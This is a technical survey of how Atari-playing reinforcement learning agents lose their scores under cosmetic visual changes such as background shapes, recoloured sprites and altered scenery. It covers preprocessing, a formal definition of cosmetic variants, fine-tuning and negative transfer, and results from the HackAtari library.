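# Brittleness of Atari-trained agents to cosmetic visual changes

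## What does an Atari agent see, and when is a change to the picture cosmetic?

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error. The network picks actions, and a learning rule adjusts it so that actions that led to more points become more likely. Atari video games have been a standard test of the method since the early 2010s, and programs trained on them can outscore expert human players using only the pixels on the screen. Many of these programs fail when somebody changes how the game looks but not how it plays, a weakness researchers call brittleness. A different colour, or an extra shape that touches nothing, can make an agent lose most of its score, while a person would keep playing as before. Describing these changes exactly requires some knowledge of what the agent receives as input, which is much less than what appears on a television.

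### The games and the agents

Most of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), a common programming interface to dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console released in 1977. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, built it on Stella, an open-source emulator (a program that runs the original cartridges by imitating the console). The console has 128 bytes of working memory, a screen 160 pixels wide and 210 high, a palette of 128 colours and a joystick with 18 possible inputs (nine stick positions, with or without the button). The ALE turns each game into a learning problem by reading the score, and the reward at each step is usually the change in score since the previous step. The 128 bytes and the joystick input are enough to work out what the console will do next, so the bytes can represent the state of the game, but the agent normally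 gets the picture instead.

The best-known agent of this kind is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, first trained on seven games. Its network takes in the picture and puts out one number for each action, $Q(s,a)$. That number estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and plays well from then on, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. To play, the agent takes the action with the highest number, apart from a small share of random moves that keep it exploring. To learn, it checks each estimate against a better-informed one from a step later. If action $a$ brought reward $r$ and led to situation $s'$, the target is

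$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

and training shifts the network's weights so as to shrink $(y - Q(s,a))^2$. The examples come from a replay memory, a store of past play from which the algorithm draws at random, because consecutive frames are too alike to learn from efficiently. Nobody tells the network what a ball or a paddle is. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball and a paddle, the 2013 agent averaged 168 points against 31 for the human expert.

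Policy-gradient agents do not rank actions by estimated value. Their network puts out a probability for each action, and training raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. The expectation usually comes from a second output of the network; an actor-critic method, in the terms of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), learns a policy and an estimate of how good each state is, side by side. Four such methods recur in the tests of visual brittleness:

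- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) runs many copies of the agent in parallel, and each copy applies its updates to a shared network whenever it has them ready. The parallel games supply varied experience, so A3C needs no replay memory. *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reported a better average score over 57 games than earlier methods, in half the training time and on 16 processor cores.
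- A2C is the synchronous version: the copies move in step and share a single network, as *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts it.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) limits how much a single update can gain by moving the action probabilities away from where they were.
- IMPALA spreads the work over many machines, some playing and some learning, and corrects for the fact that the players run a slightly outdated copy of the network.

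These agents were customarily trained and scored on the same game. To guard against overfitting, Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods' settings on five games before reporting results on fifty others. This tested the methods on new games, but each agent still learned for 5,000 episodes of one game and was scored on 500 further episodes of the same game. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) still found that most work trained agents separately in each game, and in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) describe identical training and test environments as the usual practice. High scores on 57 games are therefore good evidence that an algorithm is general, but hardly any evidence about what one trained agent would do if its game looked different.

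The games are also fully deterministic, so a program can score well by memorising a sequence of joystick moves and never looking at the screen. No cosmetic change would affect such a program. To rule this out, Machado and colleagues added "sticky actions" to the ALE, which make the console ignore the new action and repeat the last one with some probability, now usually 25%. Only the Brute, a method that searches for good fixed sequences, did substantially worse. DQN's scores dropped in just three games, Breakout, Gopher and Pong. DQN therefore does respond to the picture, and it makes sense to ask which parts.

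### From the screen to the network

A single Breakout screen goes through the following steps on its way to a typical agent.

1. The emulator draws a colour frame of 210 by 160 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. That makes 100,800 numbers. The console runs at 60 frames a second, but the agent chooses an action only on every fourth frame and the emulator repeats the action in between, which leaves 15 decisions a second.
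2. The processing code compares the latest frame with the one before it and keeps the larger value at each pixel. Atari programmers often drew an object only on every other frame, relying on the slow fade of 1970s television screens to hide the flicker, and the maximum puts such objects back.
3. The code converts the result to greyscale, one brightness value per pixel.
4. It shrinks the image to 84 by 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers.
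5. It stacks this image with the three before it. One still image cannot show which way the ball is moving, and four of them, spread over about a fifth of a second, can.
6. The stack of 28,224 numbers enters a convolutional network, whose first layers slide small filters over the image and respond to the same local pattern wherever it occurs. In the 2013 DQN these were 16 filters of 8 by 8 pixels and then 32 filters of 4 by 4. A layer of 256 units follows, and then one output per action.
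7. The agent acts on those outputs, and the emulator moves the game on.

Each of these steps affects what the agent sees. The 2013 agent lacked the second step, and Mnih and colleagues noticed that acting on every fourth frame made the lasers in Space Invaders invisible, because the lasers blinked in time with the skipped frames. They used every third frame for that game instead. Shrinking the picture also loses detail. An object two pixels square on the console's screen covers less than the area of one pixel in the small image.

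Settings also differ between studies. The original DQN shrank the screen to 110 by 84 and cropped it to a square that roughly covered the playing area, and Bellemare and colleagues let their agents act on every fifth frame. Farama's *Environments*, the documentation of the current ALE, lists colour, greyscale and raw memory as possible inputs. It also lists two standard set-ups for each game, one with a frame skip of four and sticky actions and one with neither, and warns that sticky actions can lower scores. Blüml and colleagues trained their PPO agents in 2025 on four greyscale images of 84 by 84, so the recipe above is still in use. Because settings vary, each result applies to an agent together with its processing.

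This matters most for colour. Some of the methods that preceded DQN gave each of the 128 colours its own channel. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that many Atari games use one colour for each type of object, so separate colour channels come close to giving the agent a map of each object type. Repainting an object would move it to a different channel for such an agent. A greyscale agent gets only one brightness value for each pixel, so the same change may barely affect its input.

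### What greyscale does to colour

The usual conversion, as OpenCV's *Color conversions* gives it for a widely used image-processing library, is a weighted sum of the three colour values:

$$Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$$

Green counts for most and blue for very little, roughly as in human perception of brightness. Take a brick red with the values (200, 72, 72) and a leaf green with the values (72, 160, 72). The red comes to

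$$0.299 \times 200 + 0.587 \times 72 + 0.114 \times 72 = 59.8 + 42.3 + 8.2 \approx 110$$

and the green to

$$0.299 \times 72 + 0.587 \times 160 + 0.114 \times 72 = 21.5 + 93.9 + 8.2 \approx 124.$$

Anyone with ordinary colour vision can tell the two colours apart, but for the agent they differ by only about 13 steps on a scale of 255, or some 5% of the range. A neutral grey of (110, 110, 110) has the same value as the red after rounding, so swapping one for the other would leave the agent's input unchanged and could not lower its score. Turning a black background into that same red, however, raises every background pixel from 0 to 110. How drastic a recolouring looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it changes the network's input, so a test that reports a colour change without the brightness values doesn't show how large the change was for the agent.

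### A definition of a cosmetic change

Machado and colleagues describe a game in the standard way, as a Markov decision process $\langle S, A, p, r \rangle$, where $S$ is the set of states, $A$ is the set of actions, $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $r(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. To define a cosmetic change, we also need the function $\omega$ that turns a state into the processed image, so we write the standard game as $\langle S, A, p, r, \omega \rangle$. A variant is cosmetic if it has the form $\langle S, A, p, r, \omega' \rangle$, with the same states, actions, transitions and rewards but a different picture.

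It follows that the variant is no harder than the original, on one condition. Suppose that whenever two states looked different in the old picture they still look different in the new one. Then some function $h$ translates new pictures back into old ones, so that $h(\omega'(s)) = \omega(s)$ for every state $s$. Now take any policy $\pi$ for the standard game (a rule that assigns action probabilities to pictures) and build a policy for the variant by translating first and then applying the old rule:

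$$\pi'(o) = \pi(h(o)).$$

In every state, $\pi'$ gives the same action probabilities as $\pi$ did before the change. The transitions and rewards are also the same, so the expected score is the same. This holds for any policy, including the best one, so if the translation also works in the opposite direction, the best attainable scores in the two games are equal. When the agent sees a stack of four images, $h$ applies to each one. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because the new picture can make two states look the same without lowering the score if the policy acts identically in both.

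By this argument, a good policy for the variant exists, but the trained network may not compute it. The network was trained only on pictures that $\omega$ produced, so its outputs on pictures from $\omega'$ could be nearly anything. A zero-shot test measures how the trained agent behaves on the variant with no further training. Because the variant is no harder than the original game, a real fall in score must come from the agent.

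A change to the picture is purely cosmetic only if it hides no information from the agent. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a road full of traffic. Recolouring the cars is purely cosmetic if the new colour still stands out from the road in greyscale, because every car keeps its position and speed and still knocks the chicken back. Adding a shape to the background of Breakout is also purely cosmetic, provided that the shape never covers the ball.

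A thick line drawn across Breakout, by contrast, can hide the ball. While the ball is behind the line, states that differ only in the ball's position produce the same picture, so no function $h$ can recover the missing information. Little is lost if the ball is hidden in just one or two of the four stacked images, because the others still show its course, but a wider line would make the game harder for anybody. Colour changes can also hide the ball. If the ball is painted in the red from the example above and the background in the grey, a person sees a red ball on grey, but the agent receives a blank field. Whether a change hides something from the agent therefore depends on the processed image, which a colour screenshot doesn't show.

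One variant in Blüml and colleagues' HackAtari library stops the cars in Freeway, which changes $p$ and is a game-state edit. Any single frame can look ordinary, but crossing the road becomes trivial. Most of the game modes that the ALE offers are also game-state edits, since the console's switches could change a game's dynamics or add new actions. Blüml and colleagues also shift the shields in Space Invaders sideways by one or three pixels. People often do not notice the shift, but it is not cosmetic, because a shield in a new place stops different shots.

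## What happens when shapes are added to the background of Breakout?

In *Transfer Learning for Related Reinforcement Learning Tasks via Image-to-Image Translation*, Gamrian and Goldberg (2019) trained an agent on standard Breakout, then tested it with simple shapes drawn in the background. The agent's score fell from about 300 points to 3 or fewer, although the ball, paddle and bricks behaved as before. When they continued training the agent on the altered game, it learned no faster than a new network trained from scratch, and in some cases it did worse.

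### The agent and the four variants

The agent was an A3C network, trained with 32 copies playing in parallel. It received one greyscale image of 80 by 80 pixels at a time instead of the usual stack of four, so it relied on an LSTM (long short-term memory) layer to follow the ball's motion. This layer carries numbers over from each step to the next and can keep track of where the ball has been. An unfamiliar shape can therefore affect such an agent through the current image or through what earlier images left in the memory.

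Gamrian and Goldberg say that this set-up reaches over 400 points on standard Breakout. For the zero-shot tests they stopped training once the agent had reached 300, which took 43 million frames. That agent scored 302 on the standard game and then played the four variants:

| Variant | What they added | Score with no further training |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rectangle | One rectangle the size of a brick, always in the same place | 3 |
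| Moving square | A square that moves to one of three fixed places every 1,000 steps | 0 |
| Green lines | Lines of different sizes across the background | 2 |
| Diagonals | Diagonal lines on the left side of the background | 0 |

Each score comes from a single test game, so the difference between 3 and 0 is not meaningful. All four are close to the average of 1.2 points that random joystick moves scored in the 2013 tests by Mnih and colleagues. The constant rectangle is the most surprising case. It is only as big as one brick and never moves, so almost every pixel the agent received was the same as in the standard game.

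The green lines hide part of the ball in some frames, so they are not a purely cosmetic change. But this can't be why the agent scored so badly, because it did just as badly on the other three variants, where Gamrian and Goldberg mention no such problem. The same agent also scored 300 on the green-lines game when a second network translated each frame back to look like the original game, so enough of the ball must have remained visible.

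### Training the agent further

An agent that scores near zero may still have learned something useful about Breakout. Its network might encode how to meet a bouncing ball but process the new picture incorrectly. If so, a little practice on the variant should restore the score much faster than training a new network would. Fine-tuning relies on this idea and is standard in image recognition, where engineers adapt a network trained on one set of pictures to another.

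Gamrian and Goldberg tried four forms of fine-tuning on each variant and compared them with training from scratch. The forms differ in which layers start from the old weights and which of those layers stay frozen, meaning their weights don't change during the new training.

| Setting | Copied from the trained network | Frozen | Started from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Nothing | Nothing | All layers |
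| Full fine-tuning | All layers | Nothing | Nothing |
| Random output | Convolutional and LSTM layers | Nothing | Output layers |
| Partial fine-tuning | All layers | First three convolutional layers | Nothing |
| Partial, random rest | First three convolutional layers | The same three layers | All other layers |

Resetting the output layers discards the last step of the old policy but keeps the features that fed it. Freezing the early layers preserves the visual features they learned, so the later layers must use those features as they are. Both methods are reasonable to try if the early layers have learned something general, such as how to detect edges and small moving objects.

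Every run lasted 60 million frames, well above the 43 million the original agent needed to reach 300 points. Gamrian and Goldberg ran each setting three times with different random seeds and averaged the scores. None of the four forms of fine-tuning beat training from scratch, and at best they took just as long. With the constant rectangle, networks trained from scratch reliably passed 300 points, while those that began with trained weights had trouble getting past 200 and their results varied widely.

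That variation makes the average hard to interpret. A mean of 200 could come from three runs that all level off at 200, or from two that reach 300 and one that stays at zero. The wide variation rules out the first case and fits the second, in which training mostly succeeds and occasionally fails outright. But runs that ended at 30, 200 and 370 would have the same mean and almost the same standard deviation, so the averaged curves don't show whether one run failed completely or the runs were scattered.

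The runs from scratch also confirm that agents can learn the game with a rectangle, as the argument about translating pictures implied. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced the library of that name, likewise reports that agents trained directly on its modified games learn to master them. The poor result of fine-tuning is therefore at least partly due to the earlier training.

### Negative transfer

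Researchers call it negative transfer when earlier training leaves an agent worse off on a new task than no earlier training at all. To measure it, they need a second agent that starts from random weights and gets the same amount of practice on the new task. A common measure is a ratio,

$$T = \frac{\text{performance of the pre-trained agent}}{\text{performance of the agent trained from scratch}},$$

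where a value above 1 means that the earlier training helped and a value below 1 means that it hurt. The frames spent on the original game do not count, which favours the pre-trained agent.

The answer can depend on how performance is measured, since an agent may start higher, learn faster or finish higher without doing all three. *Domain Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning on the Atari* (2018) describes a transfer between Pong and Breakout in which the adapted agent settled on a policy about 800,000 samples sooner than the baseline but ended with a lower score, so the transfer was positive for speed but negative for final score. The result for the constant rectangle in Breakout is less ambiguous, since Gamrian and Goldberg's fine-tuned networks were still behind after 60 million frames.

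### Do the Pong experiments agree?

Gamrian and Goldberg describe their findings as consistent with earlier ones on Pong. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) had trained A3C agents on Pong and on altered versions of it. One version added noise to the picture, others had a black or a white background, one shrank the picture to 75% and shifted it, and three flipped it horizontally, vertically or both ways. For a person, a flip is a much bigger change than a rectangle in the background. If the picture is upside down, pushing the joystick up moves the paddle down the screen. But a flip still changes only the observation, because the underlying game is the same and flipping the image back would undo the change.

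Rusu and colleagues wanted to show the merits of a new design, the progressive network. It starts as an ordinary network, or column, trained on the first game. For the next game they freeze that column and add another with random weights. Each layer in the new column receives the output of the layer below it, and also, through extra connections, the output of the corresponding layer in the old column. In its simplest form, layer $i$ of the second column computes

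$$h_i^{(2)} = f\left(W_i\,h_{i-1}^{(2)} + U_i\,h_{i-1}^{(1)}\right),$$

where $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$ are the outputs of the old and the new column, $f$ is a simple nonlinear function, and training adjusts the weights $W_i$ and $U_i$. If the old features are useful, $U_i$ can draw on them. If they are misleading, training can shrink $U_i$ towards zero and build new features through $W_i$. The old column never changes, so nothing the agent learned about the first game gets lost. The drawback, as Gamrian and Goldberg point out, is that the number of weights grows with the square of the number of tasks.

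The results on the Pong variants, with training from scratch set at 100%, were as follows:

| Method | Mean transfer score | Median transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the output layer only | 35% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning all layers | 181% | 160% |
| Two columns, the first one random and frozen | 134% | 131% |
| Progressive network, two columns | 209% | 169% |
| Progressive network, three columns | 222% | 183% |

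The row with the random column is a control. That column has learned nothing, so the extra 34% in the mean must come from the larger network or some other side effect of the design. A real progressive network does considerably better, which means the features learned on the first version of Pong do help on the next.

These numbers support Gamrian and Goldberg's statement only in part. Training just the output layer failed badly on most Pong variants, which fits their finding that old features can get in the way. But the two papers found opposite results for full fine-tuning, the form that matters most. When Rusu and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers, the agents did much better than agents trained from scratch, while in Breakout full fine-tuning never gave an advantage.

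Some of this may come from how Rusu and colleagues measured performance. They used the area under the learning curve, which is the average score over training, so an agent that improves early rates highly even if others catch up later. They also ran 25 training jobs with different settings for each experiment and averaged the best three. That average reflects how a method performs when well tuned, whereas three runs at fixed settings reflect how it typically performs. Neither difference easily explains the Breakout result with the rectangle, where the fine-tuned networks were behind at the end, so the game or the kind of change must matter too.

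A third set of experiments suggests that the kind of visual change matters a lot. Hsu, Shen and Chen (2018), in *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, trained a DQN agent on Pong for 10 million frames, then tested it on altered pictures without further training. A game of Pong ends when one side has 21 points, so the worst possible result is −21. The agent averaged −15.9 over ten games with random noise added to the picture, and −20.9 with the colours inverted. Inverting removes no information, since subtracting every brightness value from the maximum would restore the original picture exactly.

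Ordinary full fine-tuning then worked very well with the noise, reaching a transfer score of 2, the top of the scale. With inverted colours, the fine-tuned agent did not learn the game, though a network with random weights did. These results are averages over three runs. The algorithm, game and fine-tuning method were the same in both cases, but transfer went from strongly positive to strongly negative depending on how the image was changed.

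Hsu and colleagues also made their own version of Breakout with a paddle 30 pixels wide and fine-tuned agents on harder levels with paddles of 20, 10 and 5 pixels. All the agents that started from trained weights reached stable scores within a million steps, and the agent trained from scratch did worst. Narrowing the paddle changes the game state and makes the game harder, but it barely changes the picture. The comparison with Gamrian and Goldberg is loose because the algorithm and the program differ, but it suggests that nothing about Breakout itself prevents a trained network from learning more.

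### Why would a trained network learn more slowly than a new one?

A3C samples its actions from the probabilities its network outputs, so it explores little when those probabilities are lopsided. After tens of millions of frames of training they can be very lopsided, and they may stay that way on images that were not in the training data. If, for example, the network gives 99.9% to "left" when a rectangle is on the screen, the agent will try another action only about once in a thousand decisions, and the paddle will sit against the left wall. The agent then returns few balls and scores few points, so the learning rule has little to reinforce. A new network gives its actions roughly equal probabilities, so its paddle moves around and hits the ball now and then, which is enough to start learning.

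Over-confidence may have slowed the Breakout agents by limiting their exploration, but it can't explain every failure of this kind. Gamrian and Goldberg noticed that their agent learned to collect its points with as few actions as possible, and such a policy might well explore little. But they don't report how certain the network was on the variants, and their training objective included a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out, which works against certainty. The runs with the rectangle also scored well above zero on average, so the agent was hitting the ball in at least some of them. In the Pong experiment, the DQN agent explores by making a fixed share of random moves, however sure its network is, and it still failed to learn with inverted colours.

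Another possibility is that the trained network has become hard to change. *AltNet* (2025) defines loss of plasticity as a gradual decline in an agent's ability to adapt to new information, and says its precise cause is unknown. Several groups have studied this on Atari games, but mostly during ordinary training on one unmodified game. *Plasticine* (2025), a benchmark for comparing remedies, uses the ALE in this way. The game stays the same, and the data shift because the agent's behaviour changes as it learns. Such tests can show that plasticity matters for Atari agents, but not whether its loss explains what happened with the rectangle.

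*Physical Atari* (2026) is slightly more relevant because the conditions changed after training. A robot learned to play Atari games, and scores fell when the researchers moved the trained policy to another robot body with slight physical differences. In Pong, the paddle moved in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The agent improved when it continued to learn on the new body. The change was mechanical and had little to do with the picture, so the result is not direct evidence about cosmetic changes. It is a counterexample to the idea that Atari networks are generally too rigid to adapt after training on a game.

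Learning can also fail when the game stays the same. In *How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*, Tyo and Lipton used Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN. They copied the first four of its five layers from a fully trained network, froze them, and retrained a reset output layer on the same game. In principle this should be easy, since some output layer can achieve the old score with these features. In Krull, an action game, the new agent learned faster and scored higher than the original. In Berzerk, a maze shooter, the copied layers brought no benefit. In River Raid, where the player flies a plane up a river, the agent never learned a useful policy.

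Tyo and Lipton found negative transfer in River Raid even though no pixels had changed. Part of the trouble in Breakout could therefore come from splitting a network and retraining only one part, at least in the two settings that reset the output layers. Letting the copied layers change as well helped in River Raid, reducing negative transfer from all six cases to two. But their result does not cover full fine-tuning in Breakout, which reset and froze nothing and still had no advantage.

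Starting from the old weights might also trap training in a passable solution. Rusu and colleagues suggest this may explain some of their failed transfers between games, where the old features seemed good enough to reach a fair score quickly but not a high one. In *Component Transfer Learning for Deep RL Based on Abstract Representations*, van Driessel and Francois-Lavet (2021) observed something similar in a small maze. Their agent had an encoder that turned the picture into two numbers, and other components that used those numbers to predict what would happen next. They inverted the colours of the maze, froze everything except the encoder and trained again. In most of the failed runs, the encoder learned a map of the maze with left and right swapped. This map gave fairly small errors during training, so training did little to correct it.

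This kind of explanation fits the constant rectangle reasonably well, because the fine-tuned networks scored far above chance but far below the networks trained from scratch. It could also explain why a mild change such as noise causes no trouble while inverted colours do, since the old features respond roughly correctly to noisy images and quite wrongly to inverted ones. But nobody has examined the Breakout networks for such a trap, and if the averages include one complete failure among three runs, over-confidence again becomes the more likely cause. Researchers could test for over-confidence by measuring how evenly the network spreads its probabilities at the start of fine-tuning, then forcing more random moves to see whether the deficit disappears.

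### How far the Breakout result reaches

The zero-shot collapse is so large that three more seeds would hardly change the conclusion, but the fine-tuning results are less certain. Van Driessel and Francois-Lavet started 22 transfers of maze agents from each of two trained networks that differed only in their training run. Nineteen transfers from one network failed, compared with only one from the other. If all three Breakout runs in a setting started from the same trained network, they could all have done badly because of that network, and even three different starting networks would be a small sample. However, most of the maze agents' layers were frozen, which probably made them more sensitive to the starting network than fully fine-tuned agents would be.

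The result also comes from one game and one main algorithm. Gamrian and Goldberg saw an A2C agent score 0 on the later levels of Road Fighter, a Nintendo driving game, but those levels change the road's width as well as its appearance. *Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (2022) found that fine-tuning a trained value function can help on Atari cartridges' official game modes, which alter the rules more than the picture. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (2018) found that fine-tuning across these modes works better if the original training included regularisation (measures against overfitting). Fine-tuning seems to help less between entirely different Atari games. *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested five games with ten seeds each and found little difference between starting the new agent with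 the whole old network and starting it with only the convolutional layers.

Breakout shows that fine-tuning can fail after a very small cosmetic change, but not that it fails on Atari games or after cosmetic changes in general. How large a change looks to a person doesn't predict whether fine-tuning will fail. All four Breakout variants also added something new to the screen and left the appearance of the ball, paddle and bricks unchanged, so they can't show how an agent copes when those objects change colour.

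## Which changes of colour, sprite and scenery lower the score?

Gamrian and Goldberg only added shapes to the background, but Blüml and colleagues changed the look of the objects, in several games and with six learning algorithms. Agents usually lost nearly all of their score when the object they controlled changed colour. A PPO agent that beat its opponent in Boxing by 99 points scored −1 once its own boxer was red. But turning every brick in Breakout red did not lower PPO's score. In other variants the effect depended on the agent, and one network's score collapsed while another's barely fell.

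### How HackAtari repaints a game

The source code of the Atari games is not public, so researchers can't edit the colour of a car there. HackAtari instead changes the console's memory while the game is running. Earlier projects had worked out which of the 128 bytes hold the positions, colours and other properties of objects in many games. According to the 2024 paper *HackAtari*, cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars in Freeway. Writing 0 into each of these ten cells makes the emulator draw all the cars black in the next frame.

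Some edits need to be made only once, when a game starts, but others must be repeated at every step because the game overwrites them. The choice of cell also matters, since a game can store the same information in two cells. Pong keeps the height of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50. Changing cell 21 moves the paddle, but changing cell 50 has no effect because the game ignores the new value and overwrites it at the next step.

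The same technique can change a game's rules as easily as its looks. In Freeway, memory cells 33 to 43 control how the cars move, and writing the same number into all of them makes the cars drive in line. Some edits to an object's colour are not purely cosmetic either. HackAtari's list of options, *Modified Atari Games*, includes a mode that makes the cars in Freeway invisible.

One option can also recolour several things. In Chopper Command, a helicopter game, the option for the background colour also changes the enemies' colour. In Breakout, a single option recolours both the paddle and the ball, so if an agent's score drops, we can't tell which of the two changes caused it.

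HackAtari can also change colours by replacing chosen pixel values in the finished frame. This method needs no knowledge of the game's memory and works for any game in the ALE. But it is slow, and the 2024 paper recommends it only for testing agents or building fixed datasets. It also selects pixels by colour, so two objects that share a colour change together. The library grew from 50 variants of 16 games in the 2024 paper to more than 224 variants of over 33 games by 2025.

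### How Blüml and colleagues tested the agents

The 2025 study, a preprint that Blüml and colleagues presented at two workshops that year, compares four value-based agents and two policy-gradient agents. The value-based agents are DQN and three of its descendants:

- C51 estimates the whole distribution of future rewards for each action and not just the average.
- M-DQN (Munchausen DQN) adds a term to the reward that makes training more stable.
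- i-DQN (iterated DQN) learns a chain of value estimates, each of which serves as the target for the next.

PPO and IMPALA are the policy-gradient agents. All six agents had trained on the standard games for 200 million frames, with a sticky-action probability of 25%. Blüml and colleagues trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded the others from public collections, which had no C51 agent for some games.

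They then ran zero-shot tests, with 30 episodes for every combination of agent and game version. Each score is an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, with a 95% confidence interval. The 30 episodes consist of ten for each of three random seeds, but the paper describes these in one place as evaluation seeds and in another as the seeds of three separately trained agents. If they are evaluation seeds, the intervals would cover only chance variation between episodes and not the differences between training runs, which van Driessel and Francois-Lavet found to be large in their maze.

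Scores in different games are on different scales, so Blüml and colleagues convert each pair of scores into a performance change:

$$PC = \frac{(M_{\text{variant}} - R_{\text{variant}}) - (M_{\text{standard}} - R_{\text{standard}})}{|M_{\text{standard}} - R_{\text{standard}}|}$$

Here $M$ is the agent's score and $R$ is the score from random joystick moves on the same version of the game. A value of 0 means no change, −100% means the agent has lost its whole advantage over random play, and +100% means the advantage has doubled.

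In Breakout, PPO scored 391 on the standard game and 4 when the paddle and ball were red. Random play scored 1.31 and 1.00. The performance change is therefore

$$PC = \frac{(4 - 1.00) - (391 - 1.31)}{|391 - 1.31|} = \frac{3.00 - 389.69}{389.69} \approx -0.99,$$

a loss of 99%.

### The scores

The study covers 32 variants of 17 games. Most of them change what happens in the game, for example by freezing an opponent or shifting a shield. The ten below mainly change how the game looks. Each cell gives the score on the standard game and then on the variant, and a dash means no C51 agent was available.

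| Variant | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | M-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, red player | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 |
| Breakout, red paddle and ball | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 103 | 284 → 261 |
| River Raid, new colours | 14,030 → 439 | – | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | 11,251 → 379 | 15,340 → 234 |
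| Freeway, all cars black | 27 → 10 | 32 → 18 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | 33 → 26 | 34 → 25 |
| Amidar, player as paint roller | 867 → 71 | – | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 | 666 → 529 | 1,481 → 160 |
| Amidar, enemies as pigs | 867 → 480 | – | 1,052 → 1,313 | 1,215 → 1,122 | 666 → 70 | 1,481 → 708 |
| Asterix, player as Obelix | 10,212 → 3,812 | 7,766 → 81,812 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 | 4,017 → 6,269 | 5,116 → 4,594 |
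| Star Gunner, no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 31,894 → 24,688 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 55,411 → 9,726 | 63,181 → 58,931 |
| Star Gunner, frozen mountains | 59,269 → 46,950 | 31,894 → 32,769 | 29,288 → 19,562 | 166,881 → 159,169 | 55,411 → 53,965 | 63,181 → 61,769 |

In Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, the variants replace the sprite of the player or the enemies. In Asterix, the player steers a cartoon character who collects objects, and the variant replaces that character with his friend Obelix. In Star Gunner, a shooting game, one variant removes the mountains from the scenery, and the other stops them from moving when the player moves.

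The River Raid scores are the most extreme. Random play averaged 1,476 points on the recoloured game, and no trained agent reached half of that. Agents that score so far below random play are probably repeating the same bad moves, such as flying into the river bank, rather than just failing to respond to the picture, though the scores alone don't show which moves they repeated.

Some differences in the table are too uncertain to interpret. PPO's score in Breakout rose from 391 to 413 with red bricks, but the confidence intervals overlap. They also overlap in Star Gunner without mountains, where PPO's score fell by almost half, because its results varied so widely (from about 16,000 to 42,000 points on the standard version). The losses in Boxing, in River Raid and in Breakout with a red paddle and ball are far too large to be noise.

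### Does it matter which part of the picture changes?

The number of altered pixels is a poor guide to how much a change lowers the score. Breakout offers the cleanest comparison, because the same six agents played with the bricks painted red and, separately, with the paddle and ball painted red. The bricks cover a much larger area than the paddle and ball together, yet five of the agents lost less than half of their advantage over random play when the bricks changed, while all six lost at least three quarters of it when the paddle and ball changed.

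The next table shows the best and worst performance change for each variant, calculated by applying the formula to the scores above. It leaves out Asterix, where the number of points on offer also seems to have changed.

| Variant | What changed | Best result | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | The player's boxer | −102% (PPO) | −111% (C51) |
| River Raid | Everything | −105% (IMPALA) | −111% (i-DQN) |
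| Breakout | Paddle and ball | −75% (IMPALA) | −99% (PPO) |
| Amidar | The player's sprite | −21% (i-DQN) | −92% (DQN) |
| Freeway | Cars | −15% (IMPALA) | −63% (DQN) |
| Amidar | The enemies' sprites | +25% (PPO) | −90% (i-DQN) |
| Breakout | Bricks | +18% (DQN) | −60% (i-DQN) |
| Star Gunner | Mountains removed | +3% (IMPALA) | −83% (i-DQN) |
| Star Gunner | Mountains frozen | +3% (C51) | −34% (PPO) |

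In the first four rows, the change affected the object the agent controls. Those rows cover 22 tests of an agent on a variant, and in 21 of them the agent lost more than 70% of its advantage over random play. In the other five rows, only two of the 29 tests had losses that large, both with i-DQN. Changing the look of the player's own object seems much more likely to cause a large loss than changing the look of enemies, targets or scenery.

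This pattern comes from a handful of games, and nobody designed the variants to test it. The River Raid variant changes everything at once, so it can't show that the plane's colour was the problem. In Breakout the ball may have mattered more than the paddle. Freeway would be a useful contrast, because its variant leaves the agent's chicken unchanged and recolours the cars, which the agent has to see to avoid. The losses there were moderate, but Freeway is a forgiving game. A collision only knocks the chicken back and delays it, so an agent that pushed the stick up without looking at the traffic would still get across fairly often. Random play scores 0 only because it moves down about as often as up. PPO's 25 points could therefore come from an agent that still dodges black cars or from one that has largely stopped dodging.

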